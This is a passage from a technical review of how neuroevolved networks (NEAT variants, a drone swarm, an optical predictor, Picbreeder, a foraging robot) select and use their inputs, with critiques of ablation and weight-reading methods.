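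A rough calculation shows why so many useless inputs slow ordinary NEAT down. A random number between −1 and 1 has a variance of ⅓. If the starting weights have a typical size of 1, 45 such inputs add noise with a standard deviation of √(45/3) = 3.9 to each output's sum. A plain sigmoid turns −3.9 into 0.02 and 3.9 into 0.98, so the noise alone can swing the car from nearly full left to nearly full right. NEAT has to shrink the 90 weights on these inputs before the car can steer properly by its rangefinders.

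FS-NEAT avoids this but starts with cars that can hardly drive. In a population of 100 with 50 inputs to choose from, about ten networks start with a relevant input, and in about five of those the input is linked to the direction output. The other output has no link, so it stays constant.

### Dropping inputs, or adding them one at a time

Unlike FS-NEAT, FD-NEAT (Feature Deselective NEAT) starts with every input connected, as NEAT does, and has an extra mutation that can switch off links from inputs. Tan, Hartley and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Feature Selection in Neuroevolution*, compared NEAT, FS-NEAT and FD-NEAT on some mathematical problems and in the same racing simulator. Overall, FD-NEAT did significantly better than FS-NEAT, both in performance and in its choice of inputs, and gave the best compromise between performance and network size.

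Wright and colleagues proposed a more systematic search, IFSE-NEAT (Incremental Feature Selection Embedded in NEAT):

1. Start with a "backbone" network that has only output nodes.
2. For each input not yet selected, make a copy of the backbone with that input linked to every output, and use NEAT to evolve a separate population from the copy.
3. Compare the best network from each population. The input that produced the overall winner joins the selected set, and the winner becomes the new backbone.
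4. Repeat until the set has the desired number of inputs.

The new links start with weight zero, so adding an input doesn't disturb what the backbone already does. The racing experiment had five rounds of 3, 7, 20, 50 and 120 generations, for a total of 200, the same number that NEAT and FS-NEAT had.

On all four versions of the problem, at least four of the five inputs IFSE-NEAT chose were relevant, on average over ten runs. FS-NEAT also ended with about five inputs, but when 45 useless inputs were available, many of those it added were useless. NEAT kept all the inputs. The table compares these results with chance and shows how much computation the search took, which follows from the lengths of the five rounds.

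| Relevant + useless inputs | Relevant share of NEAT's inputs | Relevant inputs in five random picks, on average | Chance that five random picks include at least four relevant | Networks IFSE-NEAT evaluates for each one NEAT evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 1 in 10 | 7 |
| 5 + 25 | 17% | 0.8 | 1 in 1,100 | 27 |
| 5 + 45 | 10% | 0.5 | 1 in 9,400 | 47 |
| 5 + 95 | 5% | 0.25 | 1 in 158,000 | 97 |

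Finding four of the five relevant inputs is impressive when there are 95 useless ones, but much less so when there are only five, because picking five of those ten inputs at random would do as well about one time in ten.

Two features of the set-up helped IFSE-NEAT. It added exactly five inputs, the same as the number of relevant ones, so it could include an irrelevant input only if it missed a relevant one. It also evolved a separate population for every candidate input. With 50 inputs, it evaluated about 47 times as many networks as NEAT in the same number of generations. Wright and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation, but they plot their learning curves by generation. With the same amount of computation, they could have run FS-NEAT from scratch about 47 times and kept the best controller.

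IFSE-NEAT kept some useless inputs because its score levelled off before it had finished adding inputs. With 45 useless inputs among the candidates, this happened at around generation 50, partway through the fourth round, when the car had four inputs at most. After that, as Wright and colleagues point out, even a relevant input no longer helped, and in some runs a useless one won the round. The car could therefore do without the rangefinder that such a run missed. In these experiments, an input is "relevant" if it measures something about the car's position, even if the finished controller doesn't rely on it.

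### When inputs only help together

FS-NEAT starts networks with one link, which is meant to make it easier to select the right inputs. Ethembabaoglu and Whiteson (2008) present this as a belief in *Automatic Feature Selection using FS-NEAT*, which compares FS-NEAT with NEAT on balancing two poles. It is plausible for a race car, because a single rangefinder already helps a little and the next one helps a little more. XOR is harder, because with only one input known, both answers are equally likely.

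If the two XOR inputs are hidden among 98 useless ones, linking one of them in FS-NEAT brings no benefit until the other is also linked and a suitable hidden node is in place. Only one of the 4,950 possible pairs is right. IFSE-NEAT has a similar problem. In the first round all 100 candidates are equally unhelpful, so the choice comes down to chance. If it kept picking at random until it hit one of the two right inputs, that would take about 34 rounds on average. FD-NEAT has both inputs from the start and only needs to learn to ignore or drop the others.

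This hidden-pair problem is a standard benchmark for methods that choose inputs. *Towards optimizing neural networks' connectivity and architecture simultaneously with feature selection* (2022) used it to test a version of FD-NEAT that also evolves each node's activation function. This version reached 100% accuracy within a few generations, performing the same as plain FD-NEAT and significantly better than NEAT.

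*A Comparison Between FS-NEAT and FD-NEAT* (2017) tested different starting networks on XOR problems with useless inputs, and found that within each method the choice can affect accuracy, speed and how well the method picks out the relevant inputs. So which sensors end up connected depends partly on the starting network chosen.

### What a connected input shows

How much a link tells us depends on how many useless inputs were available. The odds that a connected input is relevant are

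(relevant inputs ÷ useless inputs) × (chance of keeping a relevant input ÷ chance of keeping a useless one)

Suppose a method keeps 80% of the relevant inputs and 10% of the useless ones. With five of each, it keeps an average of 4 relevant inputs and 0.5 useless ones, so an input it keeps has an 89% chance of being relevant. With five relevant inputs and 45 useless ones, it keeps 4.5 useless inputs on average, and the chance drops to 47%. With 95 useless ones, it drops to 30%. The method is equally selective in all three cases, but in the last two an input it keeps is more likely to be useless than relevant.

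In ordinary NEAT without a deletion mutation, useful and useless inputs are both certain to be linked, so a link is no evidence that an input is useful. In FS-NEAT, it is some evidence. Wright and colleagues gave each FS-NEAT offspring a 10% chance of a new connection. At that rate, mutation alone would add about 20 links to a line of descent over 200 generations. The networks ended with about five inputs, so selection probably rejected most new links. Many useless links still remained.

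The starting network also determines whether a present link or a missing one is more informative. In FS-NEAT, an input may be missing only because no mutation ever connected it in that line of descent. In FD-NEAT, a missing input is more informative than a present one, because the network lost the link and its descendants still did well, whereas a present input may remain only because no mutation has disconnected it yet.

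Random noise is also an unusually easy useless input to weed out, because it makes the steering jitter. An input that never changes during the trials doesn't do this. For example, a gas detector on a rover that never meets a gas leak gives the same reading throughout, so a link from it works like a bias, and evolution may come to use it. If the constant reading isn't zero, setting the detector to zero would then hurt performance, even though the reading carries no information about the surroundings. Replacing it with its usual value would have no effect.

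Repeating the evolution helps to expose chance links, but it may take many repeats. In Wright and colleagues' results, FS-NEAT's final score was higher with 50 inputs than with 10 or 30. More useless inputs shouldn't improve the driving, and Wright and colleagues attributed the difference to chance, which more runs would average out. If ten runs are too few for a stable average score, they are probably also too few for a reliable count of how often each sensor gets connected.

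Redundant sensors make those counts harder to interpret. Suppose two neighbouring rangefinders give nearly the same reading, and each run connects one of them at random. Each will then appear in about half the runs, just like a useless sensor that gets connected half the time. But no run will lack both rangefinders, whereas two unrelated sensors, each present in half the runs, would both be missing from about a quarter of them. Ten runs may not reveal this difference, because two unrelated sensors have a 6% chance of never both being missing. Counting groups of similar sensors as well as single ones therefore helps, as does running evolution more than ten times.

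### Charging for connections

One response is to penalize every connection. An idle link then lowers fitness, so selection favors networks without it. Stanley and Miikkulainen decided against such a penalty, but later experiments suggest that a small one can work.

The book chapter *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?* describes the best-known evidence, an experiment by Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013). They evolved networks to detect whether an eight-pixel retina showed an object in both its left and right halves. They selected some populations for accuracy alone and others for both accuracy and short wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Wiring length affected selection only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, the networks selected for both were more modular than those selected for accuracy alone, often with separate groups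 of nodes for the left and right halves. They were also generally smaller, and many were more accurate.

So a wiring penalty removes connections and needn't hurt performance. The experiment was about modularity, though, and smaller networks can still contain idle links. Because the penalty squares each link's length, one link of length 2 adds as much as four links of length 1, and a short idle link adds little. If two sensors carry the same information, the penalty favours whichever is closer to the nodes that use it.

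Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, penalised network size directly. Their agents foraged on a grid where colour distinguished food from poison, and the colour code changed with the seasons. Each agent saw a 9 × 9 window with three colour values per cell, giving 243 inputs. NEAT evolved the wiring, and each agent then adjusted its weights by reinforcement learning during its lifetime. At the start, all 243 inputs fed a single hidden node, which fed five outputs. The starting size was 254, counting 248 connections and six non-input nodes.

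Without the charge, every agent lost 0.01 units of energy per time step. With it, the loss was

0.01 × (current size ÷ 254)

In all four environments, which had one to four seasons, the charge led to significantly smaller networks over 20 runs. The amount of food the agents gathered, minus the poison they ate, did not differ significantly.

However, the penalty on any single link was tiny. Over an episode of 100 steps, one extra link subtracted 100 × 0.01/254 = 0.004 units, while one item of food added 1, so it would take about 250 idle links to cancel out one item. A penalty this small can shrink a network with many idle links, but it puts very little selection pressure on the last few. A larger penalty would remove them faster, but it would also remove links from inputs that help only a little. An input's absence would then show only that its benefit was smaller than the penalty. The size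 measure also counts connections and nodes regardless of which inputs they serve, so the smaller networks don't show which of the 243 colour values the agents needed.

Heesom-Green and colleagues also evolved networks with random fitness scores, to see what structure mutation produces on its own. They measured how well each network balanced separate clusters of nodes against short routes between all nodes. For a given size, the networks evolved on the task mostly fell within the same range as those evolved with random scores. So in this experiment, a wiring pattern that looked like an adaptation to the task probably resulted from network size and the mutation settings.

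### NeuronSoup and its 162 features

A similar check against chance is useful for *NeuronSoup*, a network that classifies handwritten digits rather than controlling an agent, but whose input connections are evolved. A fixed, pre-trained image network turns each picture into 512 numbers, called features. A genetic algorithm then evolves up to 384 paths from the features through shared hidden nodes to ten outputs, one per digit. In Kalia (2026), the best network after 10,000 generations had 204 active paths, which started from 162 of the 512 features. Kalia describes this as automatic feature selection and says that evolution found which 162 features carry useful information.

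The count alone doesn't support that. If 204 paths each picked a starting feature at random, some would pick the same one, and the expected number of different features would be

512 × (1 − (511/512)²⁰⁴) = 168

with a standard deviation of about 5. The actual count of 162 is well within the range that chance would produce. The number of features used therefore mostly reflects the number of active paths. It probably rose during evolution, too. About 30% of the 384 paths were active at the start, and random picks for that many paths would cover only about 103 features.

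Evolution could have picked exactly the right features and still ended up with 162, so the number alone doesn't show that the selection was random. One could test this by training a simple classifier on those 162 features and others on random sets of 162. If the evolved set did no better than the random ones, there would be little reason to think evolution had found especially informative features.

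The other 350 features have no path to an output, so they cannot affect this network's answers. NeuronSoup got 85.9% of the test digits right, while Kalia gives 92–94% for a simple linear classifier with access to all 512 features. Kalia attributes the gap to the difficulty of evolving the network without gradients. That may be right, but some of the unused features might also have helped a better network.

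The network may not use all 162 connected features, because a feature can have a complete path to an output and still contribute nothing to the answer. Each connection has an evolved delay of between 0.1 and 5 time units, and signals that would arrive after time 10 never reach the outputs. The average path passes through 2.6 hidden nodes, so it has 3.6 connections. If the delays were spread evenly over their range, such a path would take about 9.2 units, and many longer paths would take more than 10. Each hidden node also responds only to the first three signals it receives for a given picture, and one node lies on 11 paths.

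Kalia's ablation analysis is theoretical. It covers what would happen with equal delays or a different kind of crossover, but doesn't include removing any input from the evolved network. Replacing each of the 162 features with its average value, first one at a time and then in groups of similar features, would show how many the network's accuracy depends on.

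## Reading the weights of a drone swarm, an optical predictor and picture networks

Weights are easiest to interpret when each input has its own term in the controller and evolution penalises large weights. Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020) evolved a drone swarm that met both conditions in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*. Its controller is a formula with 32 adjustable numbers, not a neural network. They read those numbers and also evolved the swarm again with each input removed in turn, which provides a check on the reading.

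### Eight pulls on a drone

The simulated drones do three jobs at once: they explore an area, form a radio network and locate a transmitter on the ground. Each drone has eight inputs. Six give the positions of its six nearest neighbours, one gives the direction of the least visited neighbouring square, and one gives the average of the swarm's estimates of where the transmitter is. Every input pulls the drone towards something or pushes it away, and the drone's target velocity is the average of the eight pulls:

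v = (1/8) Σᵢ (Fᵢ/‖Fᵢ‖) × wᵢ(‖Fᵢ‖)

Here Fᵢ is the vector from the drone to whatever input i locates, so Fᵢ/‖Fᵢ‖ is its direction and ‖Fᵢ‖ its distance. The function wᵢ gives the strength of the pull at each distance d, with negative values for a push. It is the sum of two parts:

a(d) = k × (2/(1 + e^(−(d−c)/σ)) − 1)

g(d) = −2t(d − c) × e^(−(d−c)²/σ²)

Both parts are zero at the distance c. If the weight k is positive, a(d) pulls the drone in when it is farther away than c and pushes it out when it is closer, with a strength that levels off at k. If the scale t is negative, g(d) does the same, but only in a band around c whose width depends on σ. Each input has its own k, t, c and σ. The input for the least visited square has a direction but no distance, so only its k matters. That leaves 29 numbers that affect the flight.

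Engebraaten and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that builds up a collection of varied controllers instead of a single winner. It sorts controllers into bins by how they do at the three jobs (10 levels for exploration, 100 for networking and 10 for location) and keeps the fittest controller in each bin. The fitness is

f = 1/(‖t‖ + ‖k‖)

where ‖k‖ is the square root of the sum of the eight squared weights, and ‖t‖ is the same for the scales. Of two controllers in the same bin, the one with smaller numbers therefore survives. Suppose ‖k‖ is 1 and ‖t‖ is 0.2, so that f is 0.83. An idle weight of 1 on an unused input would raise ‖k‖ to 1.41 and lower f to 0.62. Unused inputs thus tend to lose their weights.

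It also helps that the terms are added together, so removing an input removes only its own contribution and leaves the other seven unchanged at that moment. NEAT guarantees neither advantage. Its fitness score normally ignores the size of the weights, and its hidden nodes mix the inputs, so one input can change the effect of another.

To see which inputs the controllers used, Engebraaten and colleagues averaged the weights and scales of all the controllers at a given level of one job, then averaged again over eight independent runs. They plotted the results as heatmaps, using a(100), the pull at a distance of 100 metres, instead of k.

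As one would expect, the better the controllers explored, the more strongly the least visited square attracted them. Controllers with good location estimates were strongly attracted to both that square and the average estimate. MAP-Elites also fills the bins for bad performance, so the results include controllers with very poor location estimates. These used the fifth and sixth neighbours, apparently because a tight cluster of drones far from the transmitter produces widely scattered estimates. The nearest neighbour hardly stood out.

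### Evolving the swarm again without one input

Engebraaten and colleagues then left out each input in turn and evolved eight new collections without it. They call this an ablation study, but it is re-evolution, because the controllers never had the missing input. Including the eight runs with all the inputs, the study produced 72 collections and took about 152,000 hours of processor time. They compared the number of controllers in each collection, and the drop was statistically significant for three of the eight inputs.

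| Input left out | Heatmaps with all inputs present | Re-evolution without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Little sign of use | Significantly fewer controllers; good networking in only one run of eight |
| Second-nearest neighbour | Good explorers use it to hold a distance | No significant drop |
| Least visited square | Strong pull in good explorers and good locators | Significantly fewer controllers; exploration somewhat worse |
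| Average location estimate | Strong pull in good locators | Significantly fewer controllers; location worse |

The heatmaps were therefore wrong about the nearest neighbour, as Engebraaten and colleagues acknowledge. Without that input, seven of the eight runs produced no controller that was good at networking. This is plausibly because a drone that keeps its distance only from its second-nearest neighbour doesn't avoid the nearest one. Drones can then fly in pairs, and a pair covers little more ground than a single drone.

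Engebraaten and colleagues suggest that the numbers for this input were important but too moderate to show up. This could happen because the formula makes a(d) zero at the preferred distance c, so an input with c near 100 metres has a blank entry for a(100) however large its weight. With k = 2 and σ = 100, a preferred distance of 500 metres gives a(100) = −1.93, but 150 metres gives only −0.49. The drones' radios reach 200 metres, so a good network may well need spacings in this range.

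A small scale t can also produce a large pull. The strongest pull from g(d) is 0.86 × |t| × σ, so with σ = 100 a scale of 0.05 gives 4.3, whereas the largest weight allowed, 2, gives a pull of at most 2. Because the fitness penalises k and t but not σ, evolution can shrink t and widen σ without weakening the pull. The heatmap also averages signed values, so controllers that approach a neighbour and controllers that avoid it cancel out.

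Although the re-evolution result comes from new controllers, it is strong evidence about the original ones. A controller with k and t at zero for the nearest neighbour is equivalent to one without that input. If good networking controllers that ignored the nearest neighbour were easy to find, the runs without that input should have found them, but seven of eight didn't. The good networking controllers in the full runs therefore very probably rely on it.

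We can conclude less when re-evolution without an input succeeds. The original explorers may well rely on the second-nearest neighbour, while controllers that evolve without it may use the third instead. Other results show signs of such compensation. When controllers evolved without the least visited square, the pull from the average location estimate became stronger. Testing whether the original explorers need their second-nearest neighbour would require disabling that input in the finished controllers.

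Small effects could also have gone unnoticed. The full runs averaged 2,031 controllers with a standard deviation of 101, so by a rough calculation, comparing two sets of eight runs would often miss a loss of less than about 7%. The counts also include controllers that reached a bin by luck. When Engebraaten and colleagues retested one collection of 1,957 controllers a hundred times each, only 724 remained. This noise affects all the conditions, so it is unlikely to explain the three significant drops, but it makes the absence of a drop less convincing.

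### An optical predictor with 18 redundant inputs

The same questions arise for NEAT networks that predict rather than control. In *A NEAT Approach to Evolving Neural-Network-based Optimization of Chiral Photonic Metasurfaces*, Filippozzi and Rahimi-Iman (2025) evolved networks that use the shape of a microscopic pattern on a surface to predict how differently the surface reflects left- and right-circularly polarised light. Some of the networks also predict how strong the reflection is. The data came from simulations of 9,600 shapes.

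Each shape is a polygon with twelve corners that looks the same after a quarter turn. Three corners therefore determine the other nine, and six coordinates describe the whole shape. Filippozzi and Rahimi-Iman evolved some networks with these six inputs and others with all 24 coordinates, of which 18 are redundant. To measure how important each input was, they used the score

S = usage frequency × |average weight| × total connections

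with the frequencies and weights averaged over 15 runs and the connections added up over the same runs. The coordinates of the second and third corners had the highest scores. Filippozzi and Rahimi-Iman conclude that NEAT selected the most informative inputs and suppressed the redundant copies.

The score S averages the weights before dropping the sign, so positive and negative weights cancel. If an input has weight +2 in one run and −2 in another, the average is zero and so is S, even if both networks depend heavily on that input. With eight runs at +2 and seven at −2, the average is 0.13, and S is a fifteenth of what it would be if all the weights were +2. Weights can also cancel within one network, as with the robot that brakes on either side of a line. Averaging the absolute weights would prevent this.

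Conversely, an input can have a high score and no effect. S uses only the links that leave the inputs, so, like Garson's measure, it doesn't account for weak links further on. Redundant inputs can also cancel each other. A half turn changes each coordinate x into −x, so the 24 inputs include both x and −x. If both feed the same node with weight 2, their contributions of 2x and −2x always cancel, but each input still gets a sizeable score.

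S may also exaggerate differences in how often inputs are connected. If usage frequency means the share of runs in which an input has a link, an input with one link in each of the 15 runs has a frequency of 1 and 15 links, which multiply to 15. An input with one link in only five runs has a frequency of ⅓ and five links, which multiply to about 1.7. The first input has three times as many links, but its score is nine times as high if the weights are equal.

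For the same optical problem, the networks had about twice as many input links when the data were standardised as when they were normalised. Normalising scales each input to the range from −1 to 1, while standardising subtracts its mean and adjusts for its spread. Over 15 runs, the total number of input links rose from 257 with normalised data to 502 with standardised data when there were 24 inputs, and from 188 to 406 when there were six. Filippozzi and Rahimi-Iman attribute the extra links to standardisation, but they changed the hidden nodes' activation functions at the same time, so either change could be responsible. Some of the extra links may have been useful, since the six-input networks had an average error about 10% lower with standardised data.

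The claim that NEAT suppressed the redundant copies also has a problem. All four copies of a coordinate carry the same information, so chance should decide which copy gets the large weight in each run, as with the two light sensors that always agree. Filippozzi and Rahimi-Iman sensibly also average the scores over the copies, but a quarter turn swaps x and y (and flips one sign), so an average over all the inputs labelled x would mix the two. Their finding that x scored higher than y in the two-output networks therefore depends on how they matched the copies.

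Filippozzi and Rahimi-Iman report no ablation, but their six-input networks amount to re-evolution without the 18 redundant inputs, and these networks made the most accurate predictions. This confirms that the extra inputs are unnecessary, which the geometry already guaranteed, but it doesn't test whether the second and third corners matter most. One could test that by shuffling one corner's coordinates between shapes, in all four copies together, and measuring how much the error rises.

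### Changing one weight in a picture

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. It showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and NEAT produced the next 15 from the networks that generated the parents. Visitors could publish their results, and others could continue breeding from them.

Each network draws a single picture, one pixel at a time. Its inputs are the pixel's coordinates x and y, its distance d from the centre, and a constant, and its outputs set the pixel's colour. Each hidden node also has a value at every pixel, so those values can be plotted as a picture too. This makes the networks unusually easy to inspect, since no single picture could show how a node in a controller with 20 sensors responds to all its possible inputs.

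Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared three of these evolved networks with gradient-trained copies. They first rearranged each evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. To make the copy, they gave the same layers random weights and trained them by gradient descent until the copy reproduced the picture almost exactly. They then swept the weights of both networks one at a time, moving each weight through a range of values and redrawing the picture at each step.

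| Picture | Sweeps in the evolved network | Sweeps in the gradient-trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight changes the height of the mouth, another makes the skull wink | Distortions that nearly always break the symmetry |
| Butterfly | Recognisable changes that keep the two wings matching | Changes that often break the symmetry |
| Apple | One weight swings the stem from side to side | Changing the apple's size also changes the stem |

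In a toy example, two networks draw the same picture but respond differently when one weight changes. Both set a pixel's brightness to |x|, its distance from the vertical midline. One computes w × |x| with w = 1, and the other computes u × max(0, x) + v × max(0, −x) with u = v = 1. Raising w to 1.5 brightens both halves of the picture equally, but raising u to 1.5 brightens only the right half.

The evolved skull is more like the network with w. Symmetry appeared in its ancestry between steps 20 and 36, long before any image resembled a skull, and later nodes built on it. Nodes in Picbreeder can compute a Gaussian, 2e^(−x²) − 1, which has the same value for x and −x. Any node that receives x only through such a Gaussian is symmetrical regardless of its weights. In the gradient-trained skull, the hidden nodes lack this symmetry, and the two halves match only in the final layer.

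Orderly weights don't mean that a network relies on different inputs. The two skull networks produce almost the same colour at every pixel, so their outputs depend on the pixel's position in almost the same way. But d is redundant because x and y determine it, so one network may take the distance from d while the other computes it from x and y. Setting x to zero without changing d would give most pixels a combination of inputs that never occurs in the picture, and the two networks might then produce quite different images. Weight sweeps can't detect this difference because they don't change the inputs.

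### Are evolved networks easier to read than trained ones?

In these three cases, the evolved networks clearly look tidier. Kumar and colleagues print a selection of sweeps, which they say shows both kinds of network at their best while staying representative, and they also published the full set. But they judged the sweeps by eye, so a count would help.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They change each non-zero weight by 0.5, show the new picture to an AI model that can interpret images, and count the share of weights for which the picture still shows the same object. An idle weight passes this test, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the weights have meaningful effects. The scores are also hard to interpret because a weight counts if the model answers "yes", but the prompt printed in the paper asks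 whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, so "yes" means the opposite of what the definition requires.

Kumar and colleagues also consider the objection that the gradient-trained networks might be just as orderly when viewed as combinations of nodes instead of single nodes. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most, and the networks looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed several weights at once in random proportions. The evolved network still produced meaningful, symmetrical changes, while the gradient-trained one still produced distortions. This shows that the contrast isn't limited to single weights, but it doesn't rule out a particular orderly arrangement, because random combinations would rarely find it.

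The unusual mix of activation functions might also have made gradient training untidy. To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained networks in which every hidden node computes max(0, sum), the most common activation function. These networks contained skull shapes overlaid with fine, erratic patterns that cancel out before the output but make the weights harder to read.

The evolved networks are also much sparser than the copies, which link every pair of nodes in neighbouring layers, so the wiring may explain part of the difference. When Do and colleagues kept the evolved wiring and retrained the weights by gradient descent, the hidden nodes became partly orderly, and many were symmetrical. They also started from fully connected networks and repeatedly removed nodes that nearly duplicated others, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and produced clear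 symmetry. But the effect was fragile. For the skull, it appeared with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13.

Gradient training can also produce tidier nodes if the training rewards them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a small second network that tries to compress the picture drawn by each hidden node. They trained the main network to reduce

error in the picture + λ × error in the compression

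where λ sets how much the compression matters. Regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones, so this favours regular nodes. The resulting network drew nearly the same butterfly as one trained without the extra term, but its hidden nodes were visibly more regular. Kumar and colleagues had raised the possibility that tidy networks require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, are also co-authors of this later work, which suggests that they may not.

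Evolution does not always produce tidy networks. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used NEAT to evolve networks to match fixed target pictures from Picbreeder, with no people choosing the parents. According to Kumar and colleagues, these networks had significantly more nodes and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. The tidiness of the originals therefore seems to come more from how Picbreeder's visitors chose pictures than from NEAT. The visitors had no fixed target, and they may have favoured pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways.

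*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder, also based on NEAT, in which AI agents select the pictures instead of people. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that a skull picture from this system changed smoothly when its network was perturbed, and was less fractured than one trained directly by gradient descent.

Most evolved controllers are more like Woolley and Stanley's networks than Picbreeder's. Controllers for race cars and rovers evolve towards a fixed score, and nobody selects them for having offspring that vary in orderly ways. There is therefore little reason to expect their weights to be as readable as those of the Picbreeder skull network.

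## A foraging robot with its inputs switched off one at a time

When a network is too tangled to read, we can still disable its inputs and see how well the agent performs without them. One such network is NEATFA (the NEAT Foraging Algorithm), a controller for robots that collect food. In *Automatically Evolving a General Controller for Robot Swarms*, Ericksen, Moses and Forrest (2017) evolved it with NEAT, and one version has 50 nodes and 251 connections. In *On the Minimal Set of Inputs Required for Efficient Neuro-Evolved Foraging*, Ericksen, Aggarwal and Moses (2019) disabled its inputs to find out which ones it needed.

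In the 2017 set-up, the robots work in a simulated arena ten metres square, with a nest in the middle and 256 items of food. For 30 minutes of simulated time, each robot has to keep finding items and carrying them to the nest one at a time. A robot that is carrying nothing automatically picks up any food it reaches and drops it at the nest, but the rest of its behaviour had to evolve.

The network has 15 sensor inputs in six groups:

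| Group | Inputs | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Compass | 4 | The robot's orientation, coded as four numbers |
| Holding food | 1 | Whether the robot is carrying food |
| Near food | 1 | Whether more food is within reach while the robot is already carrying some |
| Nest light | 4 | Brightness of a light above the nest, on each side of the robot |
| Pheromone | 1 | Whether there is a pheromone mark nearby |
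| Robot proximity | 4 | Distance readings on each side, meant for detecting other robots |

Two outputs set the speeds of the left and right wheels, and a third controls whether the robot leaves a pheromone mark, a virtual version of the scent that ants lay. Fitness is one point for each item the robot picks up and two more for delivering it. NEAT produced a separate controller for each of three food layouts: clustered (a few equal blocks), semi-clustered (groups of very different sizes) and uniform (scattered at random).

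### One robot, one group at a time

Ericksen and colleagues put a single robot in the arena, held one group of inputs constant and counted the food it collected. They used the same random seed (the number that determines the simulator's chance events) in every condition, so the food always lay in the same places. They tested the finished controllers without re-evolving them, unlike Engebraaten and colleagues with the drone swarm.

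Disabling the compass did no harm in any layout. This makes sense, because food has no preferred compass direction and the nest light already shows the way home. The result is also fairly strong evidence that the controller wasn't relying on the compass alone, because the test gave it impossible readings. The squares of the four compass numbers always add up to 1, so no real orientation sets all four to 0 or all four to 1.

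Disabling either the holding-food input or the nest-light input cut collection to nearly zero in all three layouts, but the robot fails differently in each case. Without the holding-food input, it picks up an item and keeps searching, because nothing triggers the trip home. Without the nest-light input, it wanders until it happens to cross the nest, and in the clustered layout it delivered nothing in a full trial.

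Disabling the pheromone input roughly halved how much the robot collected. Normally, the robot turns back sharply when it stops detecting pheromone, which keeps it within an area it has marked. With only one robot in the arena, the marks can't be messages to others, so they act as a memory stored on the ground.

The near-food input mattered in the clustered layout but made little difference in the semi-clustered and uniform ones. It responds only when the robot is already carrying something, so it can signal that there is more food where the last item came from. This is most useful when food comes in large blocks.

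### The smallest set of inputs that is enough

The second aim was to find a minimal sufficient set, meaning a small group of inputs that is enough by itself. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of 26 methods that explain models by removing inputs, gives a precise version of this problem:

S* = the smallest set S for which u(S) ≥ t

Here u(S) is the performance when only the inputs in S are working, and t is the lowest acceptable performance. Ericksen and colleagues used a looser test. With only a given set of inputs working, the robot had to collect a "reasonably high" amount of food. It also had to collect much less when they removed one more group of inputs, and not significantly more when they added one back.

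| Layout | Set as printed | Food collected | With a group "added back" | With a group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | Holding food, nest light, near food, pheromone, robot proximity | 51 | Robot proximity: 51 | Near food: 28 |
| Semi-clustered | Holding food, nest light, pheromone, near food | 39 | Near food: 36 | Pheromone: 1 |
| Uniform | Holding food, nest light, pheromone | 50 | Near food: 50 | Pheromone: 23 |

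The first two rows are inconsistent. Robot proximity is already in the clustered set and near food is already in the semi-clustered set, so neither can be added back. In the single-group results, dropping every group that could be disabled without harm gives the uniform set exactly as printed, but a clustered set without robot proximity and a semi-clustered set without near food. The counts probably belong to those sets, and the printed clustered and semi-clustered lists are probably mistakes.

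Disabling pheromone halved the full controller's yield, but in the reduced semi-clustered controller it cut the yield from 39 to 1. Another input must have been making up for part of the loss in the full controller. The compass is one candidate, even though disabling it alone did no harm. While a robot searches, its holding-food reading doesn't change and its near-food sensor can't respond. If the compass and pheromone inputs are also fixed, the nest light is almost the only reading that still changes, and the robot may drive the same loop repeatedly. In the uniform layout such a loop still crosses food, which may be why the yield there was still 23 after the same removal. Disabling only the compass and pheromone together in the full controller would test this explanation.

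Dropping every input that is harmless to lose on its own is therefore risky. In the earlier four-input example, this would remove both matching light sensors, although the robot needs one of them. There can also be several minimal sets. Suppose a robot can find its way with sensor A, or with B and C together. The set {B, C} is minimal, because removing either sensor leaves the robot unable to find its way, but {A} is smaller.

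The printed counts also have no error margins. If they vary as much as counts of random events usually do, two runs of an unchanged controller that collects about 39 items would typically differ by about nine. The change from 39 to 36 could then easily be chance, but the drop from 39 to 1 is far too large for that.

### False readings and idle sensors

A lone robot has no other robots to detect, so this experiment can't show whether the controllers rely on their proximity sensors in a swarm. In the 2017 work, the controllers for particular layouts evolved in swarms of six. The sensors may also respond to the arena's walls, in which case a lone robot still gets some input from them.

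The pheromone test has a different problem. In the 2017 version, this input is +1 near a mark and −1 elsewhere. Ericksen and colleagues held it at +1, which falsely indicated that the robot was always near a mark, so the robot never got the signal to turn back.

In 2017, Ericksen and colleagues stopped swarms in the semi-clustered layout from laying pheromone, which holds the same input at −1 throughout. Collection fell to nearly zero, and they concluded that the controller relies on pheromone. Holding the input at +1 only halved collection in the 2019 paper, which calls pheromone "not critical". The choice of replacement value could easily produce such a gap, since a robot that keeps turning back (at −1) gets nowhere, while one that never turns back (at +1) can still bump into food. It may not be the whole explanation, because the swarm sizes and controllers also differed.

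A false reading can be worse than having no sensor. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) tests robot controllers that were trained on complete depth images and then given depth images with holes, like those a real camera produces. With one type of image encoder, the success rate was 27 percentage points lower than that of a controller that had never had depth. With a second it was 14 points lower, and with a third there was no clear difference. So when performance drops after an ablation, part of the drop may come from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

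### What to put in place of a reading

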